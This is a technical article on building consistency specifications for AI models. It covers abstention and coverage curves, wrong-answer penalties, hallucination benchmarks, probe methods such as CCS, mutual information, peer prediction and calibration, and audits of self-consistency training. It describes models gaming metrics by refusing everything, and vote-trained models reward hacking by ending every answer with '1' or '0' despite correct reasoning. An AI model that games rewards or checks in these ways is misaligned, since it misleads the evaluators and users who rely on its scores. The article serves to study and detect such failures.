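If the model also declines in step 2, no questions remain, and the model vacuously meets any minimum on the empty set. The specification's author can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of remaining questions, or by using questions that a comparable model answers correctly. A wrong reply in step 2 also doesn't prove that the model doesn't know the answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans remark that it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model "knows" an answer that it could produce under some other prompt.

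The procedure also requires known correct answers, which are missing in the cases where consistency tests are most useful. To test forecasts of next year's elections, the author can require answers about past elections, but a model might have learned those results in training and still be right to decline questions about next year's. When the correct answers are unknown, the tester can still report the number of exercised tests and the bound that follows from it.

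### Trading answers against errors

Selective prediction, the study of models that may decline, replaces a single answer rate with a curve. The tester collects an answer and a confidence score for every question, and sorts the answers from most to least confident. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

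| Questions answered, most confident first | Right | Wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| 70 | 62 | 8 | 11% |
| 90 | 72 | 18 | 20% |
| 100 | 74 | 26 | 26% |

If the author can accept an error rate of 12%, a minimum answer rate of 70% is reasonable for this model, while 90% would force it to guess. A model with the same curve that answers only 40 questions is too cautious, because it declines 30 more questions, 24 of which it would get right. The refusing model has a coverage of 0 and no risk figure, because it gave no answers. Reporting its risk as 0% is the same mistake as reporting no violations after running zero tests.

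The curve can be flat if a model's confidence has little to do with whether it is right, and answering fewer questions then doesn't improve accuracy. Moon compared the questions each small model had declined with an equal number for which the model had given its own answer the lowest probability of being correct. When forced to reply, the models got more of the declined questions right, by 6.8 for every 100 refusals. Declining the low-probability questions instead would therefore have lost fewer correct answers. The evidence is mixed, because the difference disappeared or slightly reversed when Moon instead used the models' predictions of whether they knew the answer.

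A curve for one set of questions may not hold for another. Moon also tested deciding outside the model whether to answer, by answering only when a corrected version of the model's confidence exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this did better than the models' own refusals when the correction used answers from the same questions. But at a threshold of 0.75, a correction based on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, did worse than the models' own refusals on PopQA, another set of factual questions. An author should therefore measure the curve separately for each subject too.

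### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose leaving the model free to decline and telling it what a mistake will cost. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. Declining earns 0, so answering pays when

p > (1 − p)L, which means p/(1 − p) > L.

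To make answering raise the expected score exactly when p exceeds a threshold t, the tester sets the penalty L to t/(1 − t). At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) The scores below are for 100 questions with that penalty, and the last model uses the curve in the invented example.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per question |
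|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Answers everything, right 70% of the time | 70 | 30 | 0 | (70 − 90)/100 = −0.20 |
| Answers only the 40 questions it is surest of | 38 | 2 | 60 | (38 − 6)/100 = 0.32 |

The refusing model scores higher than the model that is right 70% of the time. With the misprinted penalty of 2, the refusing model would score lower, at 0 against 0.10. The ranking is correct for a user who loses three times as much from an error as they gain from a correct answer, because that user is better off with no answer than with a source that is wrong 30% of the time.

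A specification that asks only for a score of at least 0 therefore admits the refusing model. The author should require a clearly positive score. Each question adds at most 1 point, and only if the model answers it, so a required score of 0.3 already implies an answer rate of at least 30%. More exactly, by rearranging a formula in Moon's paper:

score = answer rate × (accuracy on answered questions − t)/(1 − t).

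At t = 0.75, a model whose answers are 95% correct must answer 37.5% of questions to score 0.3. Guessing doesn't help, because any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right lowers the expected score. A required score therefore works as a minimum answer rate that adjusts to the model's accuracy. It requires questions with known answers, and preventing selective silence also requires a separate score for each subject.

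The 2026 paper mainly uses an equivalent scale, which ranks models the same way but gives 1 for a correct answer, t for declining, and 0 for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, the refusing model scores 75% on this scale, which a reader could mistake for a good result.

Real models often score worse on this measure than a model that always refuses. Without the filter, all four models in the table of filtered answers scored below a refusing model at penalties of 3 and 9, although they declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. Moon's 12 small models also all scored below 0 at a penalty of 3, from −0.23 to −1.08.

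Stating the penalty doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the small models' refusal rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Without that line, some of them declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense if their chance of being right stayed the same. One model did this on up to 40% of the questions. A tester can check for this by running the same questions at several thresholds.

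### A hallucination rate of zero

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a widely reported test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and a prompt that told the model to answer only if confident. A grader sorts the replies into c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a not attempted. The firm reports three figures:

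- accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)
- index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right. A refusing model has i = 0, so its rate is 0%, the best possible. Its index is also 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 test, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. They add that this was rare in practice, since the lowest share of questions any model attempted was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

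By fall 2026 the leading models scored far above 0. The next table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and from the firm's current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The last two columns recalculate the index with the penalties for thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. Those columns and the two entries marked "about" are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

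| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Index | With penalty 3 | With penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | 58% | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | about 65% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 4% | 48% | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | about 69% | 68% | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Declines everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

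Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same index, but Argon attempted about half the questions and was nearly always right on those, while Fable 5.1 attempted about 90% and got 20 percentage points more of the whole test right. Which is better depends on how much an error harms the user. At an error penalty of 9, the refusing model beats both Claude models, though these might decline more often if the prompt stated the penalty.

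Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59% but the second-highest accuracy of any model, behind Claude Fable 5.2. A reader who saw only the hallucination rate might think Astra was one of the least knowledgeable models. A low rate could also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On an earlier version of the firm's results page, *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest hallucination rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It must have declined or answered partly correctly almost every time it didn't know the answer, and a model of that size probably doesn't know most of the answers on the test.

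Artificial Analysis also runs a consistency check, AA-Symmetry, which tests whether a model's decision holds when its options are moved or reworded or the question is negated. The firm combines this check with knowledge tests and other evaluations in a single Decision Index, so a model that scored perfectly on consistency by saying nothing would lose points elsewhere. But in a combined score, strength on one component can still make up for weakness on another. An author who wants to exclude such a model outright should make the coverage condition a separate requirement and report the answer rate next to the consistency result.

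## Requiring that answers depend on the question

A model that answers "yes" to everything has an answer rate of 100%. So does a forecaster that always answers 0.5, if any probability counts as an answer. To exclude such models, a specification needs an informativeness condition requiring answers to vary with the subject of the question or to match known facts. Researchers who train models without using correct answers have the same problem, because rewarding only consistency can produce a model that gives one answer to everything. Several of their remedies can also serve as conditions in a specification.

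### Rewarding confidence

One remedy is to penalise answers near 0.5. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, use it in Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method for finding out whether a language model's internal state distinguishes true statements from false ones. The internal state consists of activations, the numbers that the model computes while it processes a text. CCS fits a probe, a small formula that turns activations into a probability:

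1. Take a yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run both texts through the language model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting the last word.
4. Compute a weighted sum of the activations and convert it to a number between 0 and 1. The result is p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.
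5. Adjust the weights to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

| p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The consistency loss restates the negation rule, and a probe that always outputs 0.5 satisfies it perfectly. The confidence loss also has an uninformative solution, a probe that gives 0 to both texts and so rejects both possible answers. Adding the two losses excludes both solutions.

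A probe that answers "yes" to every question, by outputting 1 for every "Yes" text and 0 for every "No" text, would still have a total loss of 0. The subtraction in step 3 rules out such a probe by giving the weighted sums the same average in both groups, so they can't all be high for the "Yes" texts and all low for the "No" texts.

On ten datasets, CCS probes averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs and 83.7% for probes trained on the correct labels. A probe that got every answer backwards would have the same loss as one that got every answer right, so the losses don't determine which side of the probe means "yes". Burns and colleagues therefore reported the more accurate of the two readings.

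### Why any labelling can score perfectly

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy both losses. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes/no labelling of the questions does. Let h be 1 or 0 for each question according to any rule at all, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Now consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h:

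1. The consistency loss is (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0.
2. Either h or 1 − h is 0, so the smaller of the two is 0, and so is the confidence loss.
3. Neither loss can be negative, so no probe can do better.

Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. If a probe's outputs p⁺ and p⁻ change to 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ for any selection of questions, its loss stays the same but its answers to those questions reverse. This requires a small correction to the confidence loss, which originally rewarded only probabilities near 0. (A probe limited to one constant output would therefore do best at 0.4, with a loss of 0.20. With the correction, 0.6 does equally well.)

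The theorems prove that such probes exist but don't prove that training will find them. A weighted sum of activations may not be able to compute, for example, whether a question has an even number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments with features that a probe could easily detect. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, then fitted CCS probes to the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many probes identified the added word every time. When the text instead said whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. With T5-FLAN-XXL, which was trained to follow instructions, the experimenters had to repeat her opinion several times to get the same effect.

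Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, found a partial remedy, which is to group texts with similar activations and subtract the averages within each group. On reviews with random words added, this method raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained on labels. They say the method does not separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates, which would include Alice's opinion.

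*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tests how much each loss contributes on five datasets where CCS works well. Probes trained on the confidence loss alone reached 81% to 100% accuracy, while those trained on the consistency loss alone reached only 60% to 70%. Blocking the 0.5 solution in other ways did not close the gap. The confidence loss must therefore do more than exclude hedging, and Schouten and Bloem show that it steers the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most. The paired texts in these datasets differ mainly in truth, so the most prominent difference between them is often the one the probe is meant to find. This agrees with the Banana experiment, where the most prominent difference was not truth.

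*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) later tested more realistic distractions. On political statements, most methods found the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt was about factual correctness. Combining several probes, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, helped only partly.

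A consistency specification can apply the confidence loss directly to a model's stated probabilities, for example by requiring an average of at most 0.1 over basic statements and their negations. This excludes the hedging model and the coin-toss forecaster, which both score 0.25, but not a program that answers with certainty according to the number of letters in the statement. It also penalises a forecaster for giving 0.5 to a question that really is a toss-up. Canavan and colleagues tested for this problem by mixing mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer and should get intermediate scores, and found that no method handled the mixture reliably.

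A separate measure can at least detect hedging without adding a reward for confidence. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) compare probe outputs for a harmful statement and a safe one, each followed by "Yes" and by "No". Their consistency score is 0 both for a probe that separates the statements perfectly and for one that always outputs 0.5. They therefore add a contradiction index, the probability of agreeing with both statements or rejecting both, which is 0 for the first probe and 0.5 for the second. The index is also 0 for a probe that accepts every harmful statement and rejects every safe one.

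### Measuring what two answers share

A condition can require answers to vary across questions without requiring each answer to be confident. The tester asks every question in two paraphrases and measures how much one answer reveals about the other. If X is the answer to the first paraphrase and Y the answer to the second, their mutual information in bits is

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))].

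P(x, y) is the share of questions that got the answers x and y, P(x) and P(y) are the shares for each answer separately, and the sum covers every combination that occurs.

| Model | Calculation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 1 × log₂(1/1) | 0 bits |
| A fresh coin toss for every answer | 4 × 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.25) | 0 bits |
| Half "yes" and half "no", paraphrases always agree | 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) | 1 bit |
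| Half "yes" and half "no", paraphrases agree 90% of the time | 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) | 0.53 bits |

A minimum of 0.5 bits therefore excludes constant and random models. Applied to basic statements, it also excludes the coin-toss and all-false forecasters, which give every such statement the same answer.

It does not exclude an arbitrary labelling. Suppose a program recognises which fact a question is about, tosses a coin the first time that fact comes up, and gives the stored result for every paraphrase. About half its answers are "yes" and the paraphrases always agree, so it scores 1 bit, the same as a model that is always right. (The letter-counting program does badly here, because paraphrases usually differ in length.)

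Xie, Hussein and colleagues (2020), in *MUSCLE*, used mutual information to train image classifiers. A common method rewards a classifier for giving the same prediction for two altered versions of a picture, and without any labels the classifier can satisfy it by predicting one class for everything. Xie and colleagues rewarded mutual information as well, which they write as a difference:

mutual information = variety of the predictions − uncertainty left after seeing the other prediction.

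A classifier that always predicts "cat" has no variety and no uncertainty, so it scores 0 − 0. One that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes also scores 0, because its variety and uncertainty are both 3.32. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, adding this reward to an agreement-based method raised accuracy from 39.6% to 59.6% when only 100 pictures were labelled.

Three details matter when an author turns mutual information into a condition:

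- It measures dependence, not agreement. A model that always gives the second paraphrase the opposite answer also scores 1 bit, so the specification still needs the paraphrase rule.
- The highest possible score depends on the questions, as in the re-pairing test. If the correct answer is "yes" for 95% of them, a model that is always right scores only 0.29 bits. The author can allow for this by setting the minimum as a share of what a perfect model would score.
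- Free-text answers can inflate the result. If a model replies to 100 questions and their paraphrases with 200 different random strings, each combination occurs once and the formula gives log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The tester must first sort the replies into a few categories.

### Paying for agreement

The same issue arises in peer prediction, for instance when a researcher pays people to rate start-up companies that may take years to succeed or fail. The obvious scheme pays two respondents whenever they agree. But respondents earn the most if they ignore the question and always report "success", because honest respondents sometimes disagree. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Water from Two Rocks*, call this the "naive agreement" issue. They point out that training two prediction programs to agree would likewise produce a pair of constant predictors.

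Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a solution for yes/no reports, and Shnayder and colleagues extended it to multiple choice. As Kong and Schoenebeck summarise it, the scheme uses many questions and pays respondents their agreement on the same question minus their agreement on different questions. Here is an invented example in which half the correct answers are "yes":

| What both respondents do | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Payment |
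|---|---|---|---|
| Always report "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Report at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Report honestly | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Report the opposite of what they believe | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Report "yes" if the question has an even number of letters | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The subtraction removes the reward for constant reports. Kong and Schoenebeck extend it to probability forecasts and connect it to mutual information. They prove that the reward when everyone reports honestly is at least as high as under any other combination of strategies, and under mild conditions strictly higher than under any except a relabelling such as swapping "yes" and "no".

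The theorem does not cover the last row of the table, where counting letters earns a higher score than honesty. It assumes that the respondents' information is independent once the correct answer is fixed, so that the truth is the only thing their information has in common. Two respondents who read the same question also share its wording, and can coordinate on that. The assumption is more plausible if one respondent sees a company's business plan and the other sees customer surveys. It is hard to defend for two language models that receive the same prompt and have learned from much of the same text, including the same misconceptions.

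*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models, scoring a model by how much its answer helps a third model, the "expert", predict what other models will answer. The method needs only weak supervision and is meant to resist deception by models stronger than their evaluators. A constant answer can't help the expert, since it is the same whatever the question, so a constant model gets no credit. But an answer that repeats a misconception can help a great deal if the other models share it. A specification that uses this score should therefore compare models from different developers, with access to different sources if possible.

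### Labels that predict one another

Mutual information gives full marks to stored coin tosses because it compares only answers to the same question. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, also consider how well a label fits the labels of other questions. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a list of claims and searches for the true/false labels with the highest score:

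score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

To compute mutual predictability, the program shows a pretrained language model all the claims but one, each with its label, and records the log probability that the model gives to the remaining claim's label. It repeats this for each claim and adds up the results. The weight α starts at 50. Labels chosen by coin toss score badly because the other labels don't help the model predict the missing one.

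However, giving every claim the same label scores very well because the model soon learns the pattern. In this invented example, 100 claims make up 50 pairs of the form "A is more helpful than B" and "B is more helpful than A". The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels | Probability given to each label | 50 × mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
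| All "true" | 0.99 | −50 | 100 | −150 |
| Correct | 0.90 | −527 | 0 | −527 |
| Coin tosses, with opposite labels in each pair | 0.50 | −3,466 | 0 | −3,466 |

Here the penalty for contradictions is too small to stop the uninformative labelling from getting the highest score. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them during the search. When two labels conflict, it tries every consistent combination of the two and keeps the best.

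Without the consistency rules, ICM almost always gave every claim the same label on Alpaca, a set of comparisons between two replies to a user, but it rarely did so on claims from TruthfulQA. The rule for Alpaca is also stronger. It requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, which excludes both constant labellings. For TruthfulQA and for solutions to mathematics problems, the rule is that two different answers can't both be true. This excludes "true" for every claim but permits "false" for every claim, so the rule alone does not explain why ICM avoided that labelling.

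Models trained on the labels that ICM found reached 90.9% on TruthfulQA and 77.0% on the mathematics problems. Models trained on correct labels reached 92.0% and 78.1%, and CCS reached 63% and 67%. ICM did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, a preference unrelated to what the language model has learned about good poems. The method therefore excludes labellings that are arbitrary relative to what the model has learned, which may not be the ones that the specification's author wants to exclude.

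*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under a pretrained model, which is the negative of the number of bits needed to describe the answers using that model. The results of coin tosses take about one bit each, while answers that follow a pattern the model has learned take far fewer. On this account, the supervision comes from pretraining, because a labelling scores highly when it resembles the data the model was trained on.

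Their main theorem covers methods that fit some known answers while penalising long descriptions. It shows that the best guaranteed accuracy comes from the model that most closely approximates the source of the correct answers. For language, the natural candidate is a pretrained model. They caution that this choice optimises a worst-case lower bound, and that they have not compared the approach with other penalties.

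The bound also depends heavily on the number of known answers. If the correct answers take 100 bits to describe, it guarantees 80% accuracy (at 95% confidence) with 10,000 known answers and 36% with 1,000, but gives no guarantee with 400.

In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, coherence was useful but not sufficient. A judge model with 0.6 billion parameters gave deliberately misleading mathematical solutions higher probabilities than honest ones when it scored them singly. When it scored related solutions together, the honest ones gained more probability. In another experiment, a one-billion-parameter model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 problems to fit one another, and its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but nobody could identify that round without knowing the answers. Early trials sometimes collapsed into a narrow set of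 coherent but poor answers, until the researchers drew half of each round's revisions from the model's original state.

They also consider the objection that coherence could favour a consistent but false system of beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that such a system conflicts with most of what a model learned in pretraining, so its coherence is low. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. The argument is weaker for misconceptions that are common in the training data.

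### Calibration and resolution

If the tester knows some correct answers, the specification can require the model's answers to match them. For forecasts, a common requirement is calibration, which means, for example, that events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time. But if 30% of all the events in a test happen, a forecaster that always answers 30% is perfectly calibrated, even though it doesn't distinguish one question from another.

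The Brier score divides into parts that reveal the problem. Let b be the base rate (the share of all events that happen). Group the questions by forecast, and let w be the share of questions in a group, f their forecast and o the share of them that happen. Then

Brier score = Σ w(f − o)² − Σ w(o − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term is the calibration error. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The third depends only on the questions, and here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. In the table, the informed forecaster answers 0.1 on 60 questions, and the event happens in 6 of them. It answers 0.6 on 40 questions, and the event happens in 24 of them.

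| Forecaster, with a base rate of 0.3 | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Informed, answers 0.1 or 0.6 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Informed but overconfident, answers 0 or 1 instead | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Informed but reversed, swaps 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

Every constant forecaster has a resolution of 0, because it puts all the questions in one group, whose share of true events is the base rate. Any minimum resolution above 0 therefore excludes all of them. A minimum on accuracy alone would favour the constant 0.3 over the overconfident forecaster, which has a slightly worse Brier score even though it is the only one of the two that separates likely events from unlikely ones. The reversed forecaster shows that resolution isn't enough by itself either, so a specification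 should set both a minimum resolution and a maximum calibration error.

A careless calculation can give an uninformative forecaster a high resolution. Suppose 30% of the statements are true, and the forecaster answers 0.3 to every statement and 0.7 to every negation, which satisfies the negation rule. If the tester pools statements and negations, the base rate becomes 0.5, the fraction true in each group differs from it by 0.2, and the resolution is 0.04. The tester should compute resolution for the original statements alone. Forecasts with many decimal places cause a bigger error. If 100 random forecasts are all different, each group contains one question, and the formula gives the maximum resolution of 0.21. Rounding the forecasts to a few values first largely avoids this.

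### From known answers to unknown ones

Checking against known answers also excludes arbitrary labellings, which pass every test of confidence, variation and agreement. A program that answers 20 yes/no questions by coin toss has about one chance in a million of getting them all right. Even with a pass mark of 15, it would fail 98% of the time. ParaRel's combined score uses known answers in this way, counting both correctness and agreement between paraphrases.

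Those 20 answers alone imply nothing about the rest of the test. If the test has 1,000 logically unrelated questions, exactly half of the possible labellings that match the 20 known answers assign "yes" to any given question among the other 980. Consistency rules extend the check a little, because a model that is right about a statement and obeys the negation rule is also right about the negation. The tester needs an assumption to extend the check to logically unrelated questions.

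The safest way to require that answers depend on the question is to grade a random sample. The tester draws questions at random from the whole list, finds out the answers and grades the model on them. If the model gets 90 of 100 right, its accuracy on the whole list is probably between about 83% and 94%, however it arrives at its answers, provided it can't tell which questions the tester will grade. This works when answers take a lot of work to find but are obtainable, for instance if an expert can spend a day on each question.

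Testers often can't obtain the answers to a random sample of questions, and the answers they do know are to easier, older or more familiar ones. They must then assume that the model answers the questions they can't check in the same way as those they can. This assumption failed in one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. They prompted Chinchilla with examples in which a character called Alice sorts texts by topic, correctly except when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. They used the other topics to decide which side of each CCS probe meant "true". The probes did well on those topics, but almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answers about companies. A tester who knew the answers only for the other topics would have approved these probes. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three other models, where CCS was accurate.

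The context of a question can matter as much as its subject, so the tester should ask the known questions in the setting where people will use the model. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that CCS probes usually do better than chance when nothing precedes the question, but usually do worse than chance on questions relevant to a long conversation that the model has just processed. This finding concerns probes, not the model's own replies, but the same precaution applies to both.

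Training on easy questions still requires the assumption. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied them to harder tasks. These probes also did worse when the new texts had a prominent feature unrelated to truth.

A tester can check the assumption when the answers are known for several subjects. With 20 subjects, the tester predicts the model's accuracy on each one from its results on the other 19, then compares the prediction with the actual result. In the experiment with Alice, this check would have immediately shown that companies were an outlier. If the predictions are usually close, that is some evidence that they will also be close for a similar subject without known answers.

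## Auditing models trained to agree with themselves

When few correct answers are available for training, a developer can reward a language model for agreeing with itself, hoping that it also becomes more accurate. Accuracy often improves at first. But in several published experiments, with further training the model eventually gave the same final answer to every problem, which earned it the maximum reward. If an auditor then tests this model with the kind of consistency check used to train it, the model will score almost perfectly.

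### Rewarding the majority answer

In reinforcement learning, a program samples responses from a model, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. For mathematics problems, the score usually depends on whether the final answer matches a known one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the known answer with a vote:

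1. Take a batch of problems and sample several solutions to each from the current model.
2. Extract the final answer from each solution, and find the most common answer to each problem.
3. Give a solution a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the model once, then repeat the procedure with the updated model.

If the program can't extract an answer from any of the solutions to a problem, it leaves that problem out of the update. This works like the guard in a guarded rule, because a model that declined a problem every time wouldn't be penalized.

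The vote can replace a label because the most common answer is often right when a single sample is wrong. In this invented example, the model gives eight answers to each of three problems.

| Problem (correct answer) | Answers before training | If the model settles on each majority | If the model always answers "1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (12) | 12 five times, 14 twice, 10 once | 12 | 1 |
| Second (7) | 9 four times, 7 three times, 8 once | 9 | 1 |
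| Third (40) | 40 three times, 20 twice, 60 twice, 4 once | 40 | 1 |
| Average reward | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 46% | 67% | 0% |

Both trained models earn the full reward, and both would pass any check that repeats a question and compares the answers. The first model always gives the same answer to a given problem, but its answer to the second problem is wrong. The other is a constant model, which gives the same answer to every problem.

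*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that vote training on a single problem leads to the first outcome. The calculation includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the pre-update model. An update that fully optimised the reward minus this penalty would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% in three updates. Real updates move the odds in the same direction, but less far. The proof assumes that each update raises the probability of the majority answer and that the majority never changes, so a wrong majority stays wrong.

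He and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confident responses. The model's preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its existing answer. Reinforcing a wrong answer didn't always harm performance on other problems. After training on single problems where the best-rewarded response was mostly wrong, the model began to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

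Settling can remove some of the model's possible answers but never adds new ones. If the model satisfied a universal rule whichever of its possible answers it gave, it still satisfies that rule after settling, by the earlier result about removing answers.

### A model that answered "1"

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with 16 problems per step and 32 sampled solutions to each. They measured accuracy on problems from three American mathematics competitions that were not in the training data. At its best, vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on all three training sets:

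| Training problems | Peak compared with training on correct answers | With longer training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 1983–2023, 919 competition problems | about equal | no collapse in ten passes |
| MATH, 12,000 problems | about equal | collapse after more than two passes |
| DAPO, 17,398 harder problems | 75% of the final accuracy | collapse after a peak at 400 to 600 steps |

On DAPO, accuracy rose for the first few hundred steps about as fast as it did in a comparison run that used the correct answers. It peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the model had gone through the set once. Accuracy then fell while the reward jumped, and the comparison run kept improving.

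After 1,200 steps, the model ended every response with a boxed "1", surrounded by incoherent text. It answered a question about perfect squares with the word "espionage" followed by the boxed 1. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

Shafayat and colleagues point out that this behaviour is optimal for the reward they used. A constant model's solutions to a problem always agree, so each earns the maximum reward of 1. But a model that solves every problem correctly earns the same reward, so the optimality of collapse does not explain why training leads to it. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a large supply of new problems pushes the model towards the simplest way of agreeing with itself. When they trained on only the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the model settled on an answer to nearly every problem, which left little for further updates to change, and accuracy held up.

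### The right result, then "0"

A constant final answer doesn't always come with incoherent text. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used the vote reward to train Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on science problems. It improved for a while and collapsed after about 500 steps. They print two responses from step 846:

| Problem | Result in the model's reasoning | Final answer | Reward |
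|---|---|---|---|
| How much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water for a given concentration | 68.4 g | 0 | 1.0 |
| The maximum speed of a wheel driven by torque τ₀ against friction kω | τ₀/k | 0 | 1.0 |

Both results in the reasoning are correct. The model could still solve these problems, but it had learned to write "0" where the program looked for an answer. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same behavior in another vote-trained model, which correctly computed 109 + 33 = 142 and then gave the sum as 0.

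An auditor has to compare the model's reasoning with its answers to repeated questions, because the reasoning alone would look competent and the answers alone would look consistent. The auditor should also request answers in the format used in training, where a learned constant is most likely to appear.

In the same experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only models with extra pretraining on mathematics kept improving under the vote reward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, got worse on mathematics while its reward rose. When they instead rewarded models for their own certainty, every model they tested collapsed.

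### How the answer spreads between problems

The proof by He and colleagues treats each problem separately, so in it a wrong majority on one problem has no effect on another. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains how one answer can take over all the problems. Ding starts from He and colleagues' finding that training on majority votes was stable with 128 or fewer problems and consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

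Ding considers N problems, each with two possible answers, "+" and "−". The model's preference on problem i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where zᵢ is the logarithm of the odds of "+". The number uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects all the problems, like a general habit of writing a particular number. The constant λ is the strength of that shared influence. Training then proceeds like this:

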